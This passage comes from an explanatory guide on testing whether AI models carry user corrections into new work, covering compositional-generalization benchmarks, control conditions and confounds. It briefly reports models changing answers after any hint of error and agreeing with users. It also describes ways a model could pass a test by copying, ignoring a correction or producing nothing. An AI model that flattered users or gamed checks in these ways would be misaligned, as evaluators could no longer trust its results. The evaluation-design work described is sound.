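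The researchers tried several remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3, in two agent programs. The table shows the failure rate, which is how often later answers on the same subject still relied on the claim.

| What happened before the new session | Hermes | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| The user took the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| The user asked the agent to correct or delete its note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
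| The agent was told to treat all notes as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Retracting the claim had little effect, because MiniMax-M3 had saved it in only about 23% of runs and there was usually no note to correct. Even when nothing was saved, the failure rate over all subjects was 30% in Hermes and 33% in OpenClaw, because the model could arrive at the same view on its own. The overall averages therefore understate how much a retraction might matter when the agent has saved the claim.

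After two requests to change the notes, about three quarters of the saved claims remained, although later answers relied on them less. Telling the agent to distrust every note worked best, but if the notes contain a user's formatting rules, it could also weaken the rules that still apply.

Mao and colleagues studied beliefs, not rules about style, and a withdrawn date format may be easier to undo. An evaluator can find out as follows:

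1. Give the correction and test it on new client documents. Continue only if the model now uses the format, because a model that never learned the rule would appear to have dropped it perfectly.
2. In a new session, have the user say, "Go back to dates like 07/02/2026 for clients."
3. Freeze the state again and test different client documents in fresh sessions.
4. Test another rule the user has taught the model, such as a limit on the length of summaries, to make sure it still works.

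The correct behavior depends on how the user withdraws the rule. If the user says "forget what I said about dates," the model should return to whatever it did before the correction, which may not mean using slashes every time. If the user says "this client prefers slashes," the rule still applies to everyone else, so the test needs documents for that client and for another one.

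## What tests of compositional generalization teach about choosing items

Users rarely make only one correction. A user who fixes a date in one report and a source note in another will expect both fixes in the next report, even though no example contained both. *Compositional generalization* means handling new combinations of familiar parts, and researchers have tested it for years. Their tests are useful here because they keep the parts the same and change how they are combined. The tests also have well-documented faults that a test of corrections can easily repeat.

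### SCAN and the missing "jump" commands

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 short commands, each paired with the actions that carry it out. For example, the command "jump opposite left and walk thrice" is paired with LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. "Opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, "thrice" means acting three times, and "and" means doing the first part and then the second.

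A network that has learned what each word does can work out commands it has never seen. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time, on several *splits*, or ways of dividing the commands between training and testing. On a random split with 80% of the commands in training, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right.

In the "jump" split, the training set contained "jump" only on its own, but it contained every other verb both on its own and in longer commands such as "run twice." The test consisted of all the longer commands with "jump," and the best network got 1.2% of them right.

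The same split with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3% accuracy. The networks had never seen "turn left" inside a longer command, but they had seen its action many times, because "walk left" also starts with a left turn. An old email that the model can open and that has the right date format would be a similar clue.

Even when the network scored well, its errors followed a pattern that the overall score didn't show. In one typical run, all 45 errors were on commands that joined plain "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. The network got "jump right and turn left twice" right but failed on "jump right and turn left."

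Lake and Baroni also added longer "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands rose to 38.3% with 8 added commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A learner that had grasped the rule would presumably improve all at once. However, these figures are averages over five runs, which can hide sudden improvements in single runs.

### COGS and CFQ

SCAN covers only a tiny piece of English. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) uses ordinary sentences, which a network has to translate into formulas that show who did what to whom. For example, "hedgehog" appears in training only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake," but in the test it is an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog." COGS tests 21 kinds of differences like this between training and test sentences. Networks scored 96% to 99% on sentences like those in training, but only 16% to 35% on sentences that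 differed in these ways.

Most of the gaps are *lexical*, which means a familiar word appears in a familiar structure where it hasn't appeared before. The rest are *structural*, which means the structure itself is new. For example, the training sentences have phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as objects, and the test uses them as subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned." Scores on the structural gaps were at or near zero. For the date rule, a new deadline is like a lexical gap. A date range is closer to a structural one, because the model has to fit two dates into a form the user never showed it.

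COGS includes only cases where the generalization is valid. English speakers say "Emma donated the book to the museum" but not "Emma donated the museum the book," and Kim and Linzen deliberately left out such exceptions. Like any set of transfer items, COGS therefore can't show whether a model overgeneralizes.

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, found a way to calculate how new the combinations in a test are. They call the basic parts and rules *atoms* and the ways of putting them together *compounds*. For example, a model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test could then ask "Who produced Inception?", which has the same atoms in a new compound.

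The calculation compares how often each compound occurs in training (pₖ) and in the test (qₖ), as shares that add up to 1:

compound divergence = 1 − Σ pₖ^0.1 × qₖ^0.9

If the shares match exactly, the sum is 1 and the divergence is 0. If training and test have no compounds in common, the sum is 0 and the divergence is 1. Because the exponent on pₖ is small, the divergence depends much more on whether a compound occurs in training than on how often. Suppose a test is half compound X and half compound Y. If training contains only Y, the divergence is 0.46. If just 1% of the training examples are X, it falls to 0.13.

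For atoms, Keysers and colleagues use 0.5 for both exponents, because they want the two sets to be as similar as possible. A good split has high compound divergence and almost no atom divergence, so that a failure can't come from unfamiliar parts.

They applied this to SCAN and to CFQ, their own set of 239,357 questions, which a network translates into database queries. The table shows accuracy on random splits and on splits chosen to maximize compound divergence.

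| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, maximum divergence | SCAN, random | SCAN, maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

### Later results

All these scores are now outdated, and they come from small networks trained only on the benchmark. The 2024 review *Language Models as Models of Language* reports that many Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, have since reached strong accuracy on datasets of this kind. In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) got near-perfect generalization on SCAN from standard networks by making simple changes to the training examples.

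A more ambitious approach is to train a network to be systematic. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a standard Transformer on many small tasks, each with its own invented language. In each task, the network saw some examples and then had to follow a new instruction that used the same words. The researchers froze its weights for the final test, so it could learn new words only from the examples in its input, much as a chatbot learns from a correction in its prompt.

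Twenty-five people took the same kind of test, with 14 examples and 10 new instructions. They gave the exact answer 80.7% of the time, and the network did so 82.4% of the time when its answers were sampled from its own probabilities. So even people who have worked out a rule may score well below 100%. A version of the method had error rates below 1% on the SCAN and COGS tasks that involve new words and word combinations. Its error rates were 100% on SCAN commands that need longer action sequences and on the three kinds of COGS task that involve new sentence structures. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) argues that networks trained in this general way still have systematic limits.

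Researchers still used the old benchmarks in 2026, mainly to study training. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) compares two training methods on SCAN, COGS and CFQ. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) kept the number of SCAN training examples at 100,000 but varied the share of distinct commands they covered from 4% to 80%. Models trained on fewer distinct commands did worse on new combinations. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) also attributes better generalization to variety. Newer benchmarks include *ClassicLogic* (2026), which uses puzzle games to test whether an agent can build complex plans from simpler strategies.

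A SCAN score for a current chatbot would be hard to interpret because the benchmark's commands and answers have been public since 2017. An evaluator can learn more from the mistakes researchers made with these benchmarks than from the scores.

### Random splits flatter models

The networks that failed on "jump" scored almost perfectly on the random split, because a random split leaves few combinations that are really new. When Lake and Baroni put only 2% of the commands in training, every test command without "and" or "after" still appeared there, on its own or inside a longer command, about eight times on average.

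The same thing happens if an evaluator collects 100 dates from a user's client reports, corrects the model on ten at random and tests it on the other 90. Most of the 90 will closely resemble one of the ten. It's better to hold out a whole category, such as every email or every date with a single-digit day.

With two corrections, the evaluator can also copy the CFQ design. Suppose the user corrects a date in a report for one client and in an email to another. The test items are then an email to the first client and a report for the second. Both clients and both document types are familiar, so a model that fails has probably tied the fix to particular pairings. With so few parts, the evaluator can list the pairings in the corrections and the test items instead of using the formula.

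### Words that only look new

Holding "hedgehog" out of the object position tests generalization if the network was trained only on COGS. A model pretrained on web pages has almost certainly encountered sentences about people liking, seeing and feeding hedgehogs, so the test sentence contains nothing new for it.

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, checked how much this matters by extending an earlier experiment on COGS to SCAN and GeoQuery, a set of questions about geography. They replaced some of the words with made-up strings, which drastically reduced the accuracy of pretrained models but not that of networks without pretraining. Peng, Uselis and colleagues, in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, report a related problem in models that match pictures with text, which became less accurate as the pairings in the test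 became less familiar from training.

A chatbot has seen countless dates written like "2 July 2026". The format can still be used in a test, because the user doesn't mind where the model learned it. But the link between the format and this user's documents has to be new. Letters to British clients are therefore poor test items, since the model may already associate them with that format.

Invented names help here too. The user's company might call its weekly client update a "tavlin," a name that no pretraining text has linked to a date format. An unfamiliar word can cause its own problems, so before the correction, the evaluator should explain what a tavlin is and check whether the model can write a decent one.

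### When the output format causes the failure

Some of the worst COGS scores were due more to notation than to language. In a COGS formula, each noun or verb has a label such as "x _ 3," in which only the number carries information. In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) deleted the "x _" everywhere, which changed no meanings. A Transformer's accuracy rose from 74.4% to 91.9% on names it had seen only as subjects and now had to handle as objects, and from 62.4% to 81.1% on names it had seen only in isolation.

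The numbers also lowered accuracy, because they give each word's position in the sentence. A network that had seen "the cake on the plate" only as an object had seen such phrases only with high numbers. Wu, Manning and Potts moved the object to the front in 5% of the training sentences that had such phrases. The network still saw no such phrase as a subject, but its accuracy on "The cake on the table burned" and similar sentences rose from 0% to 18.6%.

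The notation also made parts of the test too easy. Replacing the position numbers with random ones lowered accuracy. The revised benchmark, ReCOGS, is still hard, but networks no longer score zero on any of its tasks. ReCOGS counts an answer as correct if it means the same as the expected formula, even if the labels or the order of the parts differ.

In the date example, the format is the rule, so the scorer has to be strict about it but should ignore things the user never mentioned, such as bold type or an extra space. The format of the test itself can also cause errors. An evaluator might ask for a project plan as JSON, a data format for programs, because it is easy to score automatically. A model that has learned the user's rule well might then leave the slashes in the dates because it expects a program, not a client, to read the plan.

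A score near zero can also mean that the examples didn't support the right answer. The networks saw phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as objects, and Wu, Manning and Potts point out that a learner could reasonably conclude that such phrases belong nowhere else. In *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025) argue that the training data for a hard COGS task leave its target ambiguous or even contradict it, while an easy task needs only one generalization that the data support well. A model that fails every item of one kind may likewise have received corrections that didn't identify the rule.

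### Choosing a version by its score on familiar examples

Developers usually save several versions of a model during training, called *checkpoints*, and keep the one that scores highest on a validation set, a group of examples set aside for such decisions. They may also stop training once that score stops improving, which is known as *early stopping*. If the validation examples resemble the training examples, developers can miss the version that generalizes best with either practice.

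Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, turned off early stopping in the original COGS code and changed nothing else. Accuracy on new combinations rose from 35% to 65%, then reached 81% with a few more changes to the network and its training. All these versions scored close to 100% on familiar sentences, so that score could not be used to tell them apart. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) also found that networks trained to turn statements into questions kept getting better at new sentences long after their scores on familiar ones had leveled off.

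A developer runs the same risk by training corrections into a model's weights and keeping the version that best reproduces the corrected examples. The risk also exists without training. If someone compares ten prompts for writing notes by checking whether the model then gets the corrected report right, all ten may score 100%.

Researchers disagree about the remedy. Csordás and colleagues want benchmarks to include a validation set of new combinations. Keysers and colleagues warn that choosing settings on examples from the same distribution as the test leaks information about the test, so the result no longer shows how the model handles combinations nobody planned for. A reasonable compromise is to use one kind of new item, such as client emails, to choose between versions, and keep another kind, such as project plans, for the final test. The developer can also fix the length of training in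 advance, as Wu, Manning and Potts did.

### Tests of the same ability can disagree

A single test may not show which model generalizes best. Sun and colleagues compared six types of model on 18 splits of four datasets. Their results for T5 and BART, two pretrained models from 2019, show how much the choice of test can matter.

| Test | T5 | BART |
|---|---|---|
| COGS, new combinations | 82.9% | 78.6% |
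| GeoQuery, new query patterns | 91.0% | 77.1% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 70.3% | 63.1% |
| SCAN, "jump" | 95.0% | 0.4% |

They measured agreement between two splits with Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of models and asks whether both splits put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) ÷ all pairs

The average was 0.22. If there are no ties, that means two splits agreed on about 61% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7, the threshold for high agreement. Part of the disagreement was noise, since repeated training runs on the same split agreed at only 0.76.

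Splits that tested the same thing on different data didn't agree much better. Four tests of generalization to longer sequences had an average agreement of 0.16. Human-written datasets agreed with one another more (0.54) than datasets generated from rules did (0.22).

The models are old and there were only six types, but the warning applies to corrections. A model that handles date formats well may do badly with summary lengths or file locations. An evaluator who tests only dates should say that the result is only about dates. To compare products, it's better to use several kinds of correction, take some from real users, and show the scores separately before averaging them.

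### A checklist of five tests

Part of the disagreement arises because "compositional" covers several abilities. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) turns these into five tests that researchers can adapt to any task. The table gives a version of each for the date correction.

| What Hupkes and colleagues test | An item for the date correction |
|---|---|
| Can the model recombine known parts and rules? | An email to a client whose dates the user has corrected only in reports |
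| Can it handle longer cases than it has seen? | A project timeline for a client with 40 dates |
| Does it work out each part locally, or does the whole affect the part? | The same sentence with a date, in a two-line email and in a ten-page report |
| Do synonyms change the answer? | A request for a "customer" report instead of a "client" report |
| Does it favor rules or exceptions? | A new client report, after one correction and one quoted contract whose slashes the user kept |

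A model might format the first ten dates in a document correctly and then revert to slashes, so the evaluator should record where in the document each error occurs. A test with only one date per document would not reveal this pattern.

When children say "goed" instead of "went", the mistake is good evidence that they have learned the past tense rule, since they are unlikely to have copied the word from an adult. Similarly, a model that changes the dates in a newly quoted contract breaks the exception for quoted text, but it has clearly done more than memorize the March date. The evaluator should count this as both an error of scope and evidence against memorization.

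The model might also apply the exception too broadly, so the checklist item needs dates both inside and outside a quotation.

### Two corrections, taught separately and tested together

Suppose the user has already made the date correction. A week later, the model puts a source in a footnote, and the user replies, "put the source in parentheses after the sentence, not in a footnote." The corrected sentence ends with "(Okafor, Harbor Survey, 2024)." The evaluator writes down that this rule covers everything the user writes, including memos to colleagues. The date rule still covers only text for clients.

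Neither corrected example should contain anything the other rule applies to. The report with the date has no sources, and the source has a year but no full date. If the user had corrected a date and a source in the same sentence, the model would already have seen the two rules combined.

| Test item | Correct output | Rules that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Client report with a deadline of 07/02/2026 and no sources | 2 July 2026 | Date |
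| Client report with a source from 2023 and no full dates | (Lindqvist, Port Review, 2023) | Source |
| Client report with that deadline and that source in separate sentences | 2 July 2026, and (Lindqvist, Port Review, 2023) | Both, side by side |
| Client report that cites an article from 07/02/2026 | (Lindqvist, Harbor News, 2 July 2026) | Both, one inside the other |
| Memo to a colleague that cites the same article | (Lindqvist, Harbor News, 07/02/2026) | Source |

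Suppose that after both corrections the model is right on 90% of the items that need only the date rule and 80% of those that need only the source rule. If combining the rules adds no difficulty, the share of combined items with both parts right must be between 70% (90 + 80 − 100) and 80%. It would be 72% if the two kinds of error were unrelated, and closer to 80% if they had a common cause, such as software that sometimes fails to load the notes.

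A score of 45% is well below that range, so combining the rules caused a problem, provided there are enough items to rule out chance. A score of 75% wouldn't be a sign of trouble, even though it is lower than the score for either rule alone.

To find the cause of a low score, the evaluator should grade the date and the source separately. If the model puts the source in parentheses but leaves slashes in its date, it isn't applying the date rule in source notes. If it gets the side-by-side items right, the reason may be that it learned a rival rule that covers only dates in ordinary sentences. If it gets those wrong too, the two corrections may be interfering with each other.

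The evaluator can easily check for interference by using saved copies of the frozen state to test the date-only items after the date correction and again after the source correction. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, the second correction has interfered with the first, perhaps because the software rewrote its notes and dropped a line. This is a memory problem, and the model might combine the two rules well if it still had both.

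The memo tests whether the model has kept the two scopes apart. If the model left the slashes in memos after the date correction but changes them once it has also learned the source rule, it may have merged the two corrections into a single "house style" and given both rules the wider scope.

The order of teaching can also affect the result. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that networks trained to infer and combine rules from examples did better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed. If each rule has several corrections, the evaluator should arrange them the same way for every model. It also makes sense to teach the source rule first in half the runs, since a model that favors the latest correction would seem worse at dates if the date rule always came first.

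## Choosing the control conditions

Reversing a correction is one way to find out whether the model would have used the format anyway. *Control conditions* can check other explanations for a good score as well. Each one repeats the same test items after changing one thing about what the model received beforehand. Four controls cover the most likely alternatives:

| Control | What the model receives before the test | Explanation it checks |
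|---|---|---|
| No correction | Nothing from the earlier report | The model already wrote dates this way |
| Irrelevant correction | The report, and a reply such as "shorten the second heading" | Any feedback makes the model more careful |
| Unrepaired episode | The report with 03/14/2026, ending before the user's reply | The history of the task helped, not the fix |
| Stated rule | The intended rule in full, with its scope and exceptions | The model can't apply the rule even when told |

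### When the model already does it

Sometimes a model scores so high without a correction that the correction can barely raise its score. *SkillAudit* (2026) compared coding agents with and without saved skills. Claude Sonnet 4 got full marks without a skill in 23.9% of the scenarios, and the newer Sonnet 4.6 did so in 50.3%. No skill could have raised the score on those scenarios, although a bad one could have lowered it.

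An evaluator can keep only the items the model fails without the correction, but some of those failures may be due to chance. If the model gets an item right half the time, a single failed run would put that item in the test, and the model would then seem to improve on it half the time, whatever the user had said. The evaluator should choose the items with one set of runs and measure the baseline with another.

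*VibeMemBench* (2026) deals with the same problem. It kept 111 coding tasks on which a lesson from past work had improved one model's results. The paper reports that model's gains separately, since chance could have inflated them, and tests the same lessons on five other models. Those models' success rates rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points, and none of the gains was clearly different from zero.

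### Feedback about something else

A model may improve after a correction just because it was told something was wrong. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested this with seven models playing students who had made a mistake in mathematics. The teacher addressed the misconception behind the mistake, addressed a different one, or said only that the answer was wrong. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-OSS-120B switched to the right answer 96%, 94% and 93% of the time, respectively.

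Do and colleagues summarize this with the *Selective Flip Score*, which subtracts the average of the two control rates from the rate after relevant feedback. Here it is 0.96 − (0.94 + 0.93) ÷ 2, or about 0.02. The models could already solve most of the problems, so any hint of a mistake made them drop the role and work out the answer.

A model can't work out a user's date format from being told to shorten a heading, so an irrelevant correction like that matters more as a control when the user corrects something the model already knows how to do, such as adding up a column. For dates, a vague complaint such as "that date isn't right" is also a useful control, because the model might respond by trying another common format and, with only a few to choose from, pick the user's by chance.

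The simulated student in *AdaTutor* (2026) passed this kind of control. It received five kinds of feedback, including a bare request to try again and the final answer with no explanation. The student's recorded knowledge changed only after feedback that addressed its actual difficulty.

The control text should be about as long as the real correction. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that deleting a skill also shortens the prompt, so the comparison changes two things at once. *VibeMemBench* replaced the useful lesson with a passage of everyday sentences, and three models' solve rates were 0.7 to 3.4 points lower than with no memory. Extra text alone therefore didn't explain the gains from the real lessons. But every task got the same passage, so it can't have matched the length of each lesson it replaced.

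An evaluator can also keep the memory fixed and change the task. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), a memory helped in 36.0% of pairings with a task whose answer it contained, 6.8% of pairings with a matched control task, and 9.4% of pairings with a random task.

### The stated rule and the normalized transfer score

The stated-rule condition shows whether a model that fails after a correction can follow the rule when told it directly. The evaluator should put the stated rule where the correction would go, in the conversation or the saved notes, so that the model is equally likely to overlook either one.

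The stated rule must also include everything the scorer enforces. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) re-examined *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent skills, and found that several of the largest gains were on tasks where the grader's requirements didn't match the instructions. If the date scorer rejects "02 July 2026" but the stated rule doesn't mention leading zeros, the model will do worse in this condition than it should.

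The *normalized transfer score* shows how much of the improvement from stating the rule the model also got from the correction:

normalized transfer = (corrected − uncorrected) ÷ (stated rule − uncorrected)

Suppose a model gets 20% of new client dates right with no correction, 65% after the correction and 95% with the rule stated. Its score is (65 − 20) ÷ (95 − 20) = 0.60. A score of 0 means the correction had no effect, and 1 means it worked as well as stating the rule. The formula has the same form as the *performance gap recovered*, a measure used in research on training strong models with weaker ones. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits that measure to Burns and colleagues.

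The score is least reliable when the denominator is small. If the model gets 88 of 100 items right without the correction and 92 with the rule stated, each item changes the score by 0.25. A corrected score of 91 then gives 0.75, and one of 87 gives −0.25, although a difference of four items could easily be due to chance.

The denominator can be negative. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) reports an ethics test on which the weak model scored 0.894, above the supposed ceiling of 0.865. The paper treats the ratio as invalid then, and an evaluator should do the same when stating the rule doesn't improve the score.

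A model can also score high while performing poorly. If its accuracy goes from 20% to 29% after the correction and reaches only 30% with the rule stated, it scores 0.90 but still gets most dates wrong. Stating the rule also doesn't always produce the highest accuracy. In *MatheMagic*, GPT-5 did better with many examples than with the rule, which would give a score above 1.

Averages cause another problem. Suppose an evaluator tests two rules:

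| | Uncorrected | Corrected | Stated rule | Normalized transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rule | 10% | 50% | 90% | 0.50 |
| Second rule | 85% | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |
| Average of the columns | 47.5% | 70% | 90% | 0.53 |

Averaging the two transfer scores gives 0.75, but calculating the score from the average percentages gives 0.53. The same problem occurs in education research with *normalized gain*, a similar measure of how much a class learns. *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial Achievement Spectrum* (2026) cites a finding by Bao that the gain calculated from class averages generally differs from the average of the students' own gains. The evaluator should say which calculation they used and always report the three percentages behind the ratio.

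The formula applies only to in-scope items. On an out-of-scope item, such as a memo to a colleague, a good model leaves the slashes alone both with no correction and with the rule stated, so the denominator should be close to zero.

### The same episode before and after repair

Evaluators are most likely to leave out the unrepaired episode when choosing controls. *After the Fix* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) is a study of 3,300 runs centered on this control. An agent failed a task, and a simulated user gave feedback until the agent produced an acceptable result. The agent then started a related task with a record of only the failed attempt, a record that also included the repair, or no memory.

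They used 100 pairs of tasks from ThinkingBox, a benchmark of insurance and consulting work, and 100 from APEX, which covers banking, law and consulting. They ran the APEX pairs twice, once with the files from the first task carried over and once with only text. They tested 11 conditions in each of these three settings. The table shows the percentage of second tasks the agent completed. Cells with two figures show results with memory from before and after the repair.

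| What the agent received | ThinkingBox | APEX, files carried over | APEX, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 42 | 44 | 47 |
| Only the state in which the first task ended | 37 / 36 | 45 / 44 | 45 / 47 |
| Full history | 23 / 67 | 42 / 41 | 45 / 45 |
| A skill written from the history | 35 / 64 | 39 / 42 | 44 / 45 |
| A mixture of general lessons or summary and specific details | 28 / 60 | 41 / 45 | 48 / 40 |
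| Summary of the accepted result | 56 | 40 | 40 |
| That summary and the accepted attempt | 67 | 44 | 52 |

In ThinkingBox, repairing the full history raised success from 23% to 67%, a gain of 44 points. But with no memory the agent completed 42% of the tasks, so the repaired history was only 25 points better than a fresh start. The other 19 points came from undoing the failed history's harm.

Zhang and Lin show this by following each task through the three conditions. These are the counts for full histories in ThinkingBox:

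| No memory | Before repair | Succeeded after repair | Failed after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | Succeeded | 14 | 1 |
| Succeeded | Failed | 22 | 5 |
| Failed | Succeeded | 7 | 1 |
| Failed | Failed | 24 | 26 |

The repair turned 46 failures into successes (22 + 24) and two successes into failures (1 + 1), which gives the 44 points. In 22 of the 46, the agent had also succeeded with no memory, so the repair restored something it could already do. That is useful if the bad memory is already in the system, but it is no reason to add a memory. In the other 24, the agent succeeded with the repair but failed both with no memory and with the failed history.

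The size of the gain also doesn't show which kind of memory is best. Repair added 44 points for full histories and 29 for skills, but 12 points of that 15-point difference came from unrepaired histories scoring lower than unrepaired skills. After repair, the two were only three points apart.

APEX showed no comparable gain on average, but many individual outcomes changed. With full histories in the text-only version, ten tasks went from failure to success and ten from success to failure.

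The ThinkingBox result is good evidence that something useful carried over, but it is less clear whether the correction itself helped. The agent did equally well (67%) with only a summary and the accepted attempt, without the earlier failures or the user's feedback, so a successful example may have been enough. In the date test, the matching control would be an old client report already in the right format, with no complaint from the user. Zhang and Lin also did not include an irrelevant repair for comparison, and they suggest a generic checklist as a future control.

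Each condition ran only once per task, so some of the changes are due to chance. In APEX, the two sets of no-memory runs gave different results on 17 of 100 tasks. The statistical evidence for the ThinkingBox gains also weakens when the analysis treats related tasks as groups. The simulated user could see where the agent's result differed from the required one, so its feedback was probably more precise than most users' would be.

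#### What carried over

Much of the improvement in ThinkingBox involved a procedure that required the agent to open a ticket, do the work and then close the ticket. With full histories, the number of tasks that broke this rule fell from 55 before repair to 2 after it. In one pair, the first customer asked to restore a policy eight days after cancellation, and the second asked after 35 days, beyond the 30-day limit. The right decision changed, but the ticket procedure still applied. With a repaired skill, the agent refused the second request and handled the ticket correctly.

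An APEX pair shows the opposite problem. Analysts who value a company discount its future cash because money is worth less the later it arrives, so the result depends on whether they assume the cash arrives in the middle or at the end of each year. In the first task, the user accepted full-year (end-of-year) discounting, and the agent's skill recorded that choice as approved. The second request asked for mid-year discounting. In the text-only version, the agent calculated the value both ways but reported the full-year results, 40.45 and 44.83. The correct figures were 41.62 and 46.22.

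Across both versions of APEX, the agent succeeded in all eight runs with no memory or with an unrepaired history, skill or mixture, but failed in all six runs with the repaired versions. Given these controls, the task's difficulty is unlikely to explain the failures. A local choice had become a general rule that overrode an instruction in the request itself. Near-scope items are meant to detect this kind of overgeneralization.

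### Wrong answers that have to fail

The controls are useful only if a model can't pass the test without using the correction. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) check this before testing any model. Their 24 tasks include booking travel, matching invoices and repairing software. In one condition, the agent has the final information from the start. In another, it starts with an older version and later receives an explicit correction, such as a smaller budget or a new expense limit. The required result is the same in both conditions.

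For every task, the researchers wrote a *negative control*, a scripted solution that used the superseded information and had to fail. If it passed, an agent could ignore the correction and still get full marks. They also scripted other wrong solutions, such as choosing the first offer in a list, for a total of 147. A correct reference solution had to pass, to guard against a scorer that rejects everything.

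Zhu and colleagues tested 15 models. The models succeeded in 129 of 360 cases when they had the final information from the start. When the same information arrived later as a correction, they failed in 52 of those 129 cases and succeeded in 20 of the other 231. Each case was run only once per condition, so a change in any single case could be due to chance rather than the correction. The test also provides little evidence about whether models can infer rules, because a notice told the models exactly what had changed.

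When checking the date scorer, the evaluator should include similar wrong answers. For a client email with a date of 07/02/2026, the scorer should accept "2 July 2026" and reject:

- 07/02/2026, which ignores the correction
- 14 March 2026, which copies the corrected example
- 02 July 2026, which follows the two-digit rival

*Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (Grynets, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) shows why the controls should also rule out copying. The agent translated database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL and saved its experience in memory. It scored higher with its own memory than with random or unrelated memories, so it passed that control. But 72% of the test items had the same reference answer as a training item. On the others, memory raised the score by only 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

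A simple program that found the most similar training item and copied its answer scored 0.222, while no system with a language model scored above 0.163. Grynets and colleagues then divided the items again so that no answer appeared in both sets. The copying program's score fell to 0.119, and they found no reliable benefit from memory.

A model can also pass a test by doing nothing, so an email with no date shouldn't count as a success. In another of their experiments, an empty script matched the expected behavior on 11 of 20 items because the original code raised no error on those items. The real agent matched it on one item.

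### Reading the results together

The percentages in the table are invented scores on new client documents. For each row, we assume that there are enough items to rule out chance and that the scorer rejects the wrong answers above. The conclusions apply only to in-scope items.

| No correction | Irrelevant correction | Unrepaired episode | Corrected | Stated rule | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
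| 20% | 20% | 20% | 85% | 90% | The correction transferred to new client documents |
| 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 90% | The model already did this, so there is no evidence of learning |
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 85% | 90% | Feedback of almost any kind produces most of the gain |
| 20% | 20% | 80% | 85% | 90% | The history produces most of the gain, with or without the fix |
| 60% | 60% | 20% | 60% | 90% | The fix only undid the harm from the failed history |
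| 20% | 20% | 20% | 55% | 90% | The correction transferred in part, and the wrong answers may reveal a rival rule |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% | 90% | The model can apply the rule but didn't get it from the correction |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% | 25% | The model can't apply the rule reliably, so the test can't show whether it inferred it |

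## Confounds when the correction stays in the prompt

Control conditions can show that a correction raised a model's score, but not that the model learned the rule. When the correction stays in the prompt, the model can reread it before every answer. The model might do well because it recognized a format it already knew, copied a date, followed whatever came last in the prompt, or agreed with the user, or because the user's feedback gave the answer away. Each of these is a *confound*, something other than learning the rule that could produce the same score.

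### Recognizing a familiar task

A common way to teach a model a task in its prompt is to show it worked examples, such as movie reviews labeled "positive" or "negative," before giving it a new review. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels in prompts like this with random ones. They tested six models, each with two ways of choosing an answer, on 26 datasets, and accuracy typically fell by no more than 5 percentage points. The models could already judge reviews, so the examples mostly indicated which task to do and which words to answer with.

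The date correction might work the same way, by reminding the model of a format it already knows. If so, correct dates would be weak evidence that the model could learn a house rule it has never seen.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish *task recognition*, in which the examples help a model identify a task it already knows, from *task learning*, in which the model gets the link between inputs and labels from the examples. Changing the labels can separate the two:

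| Labels in the prompt | Label for "a wonderful film" | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Positive | Recognition, learning or both |
| Random | Positive or negative, by chance | Recognition, because the labels contain no rule |
| Arbitrary | 0, with 1 for bad reviews | Learning, because 0 and 1 don't mean good or bad |
| Flipped | Negative | Learning that overrides the usual meaning |

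A model that scores well with random labels is giving the true answers, while one that scores well with flipped labels is giving the flipped answers. Pan and colleagues used the first three kinds of prompt and found that recognition alone gave reasonable accuracy. Larger models and more examples improved learning but hardly improved recognition.

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels on the examples in the prompt. Small models mostly kept giving the usual answers. The largest models followed the flipped labels so often that their accuracy against the true answers fell well below 50%.

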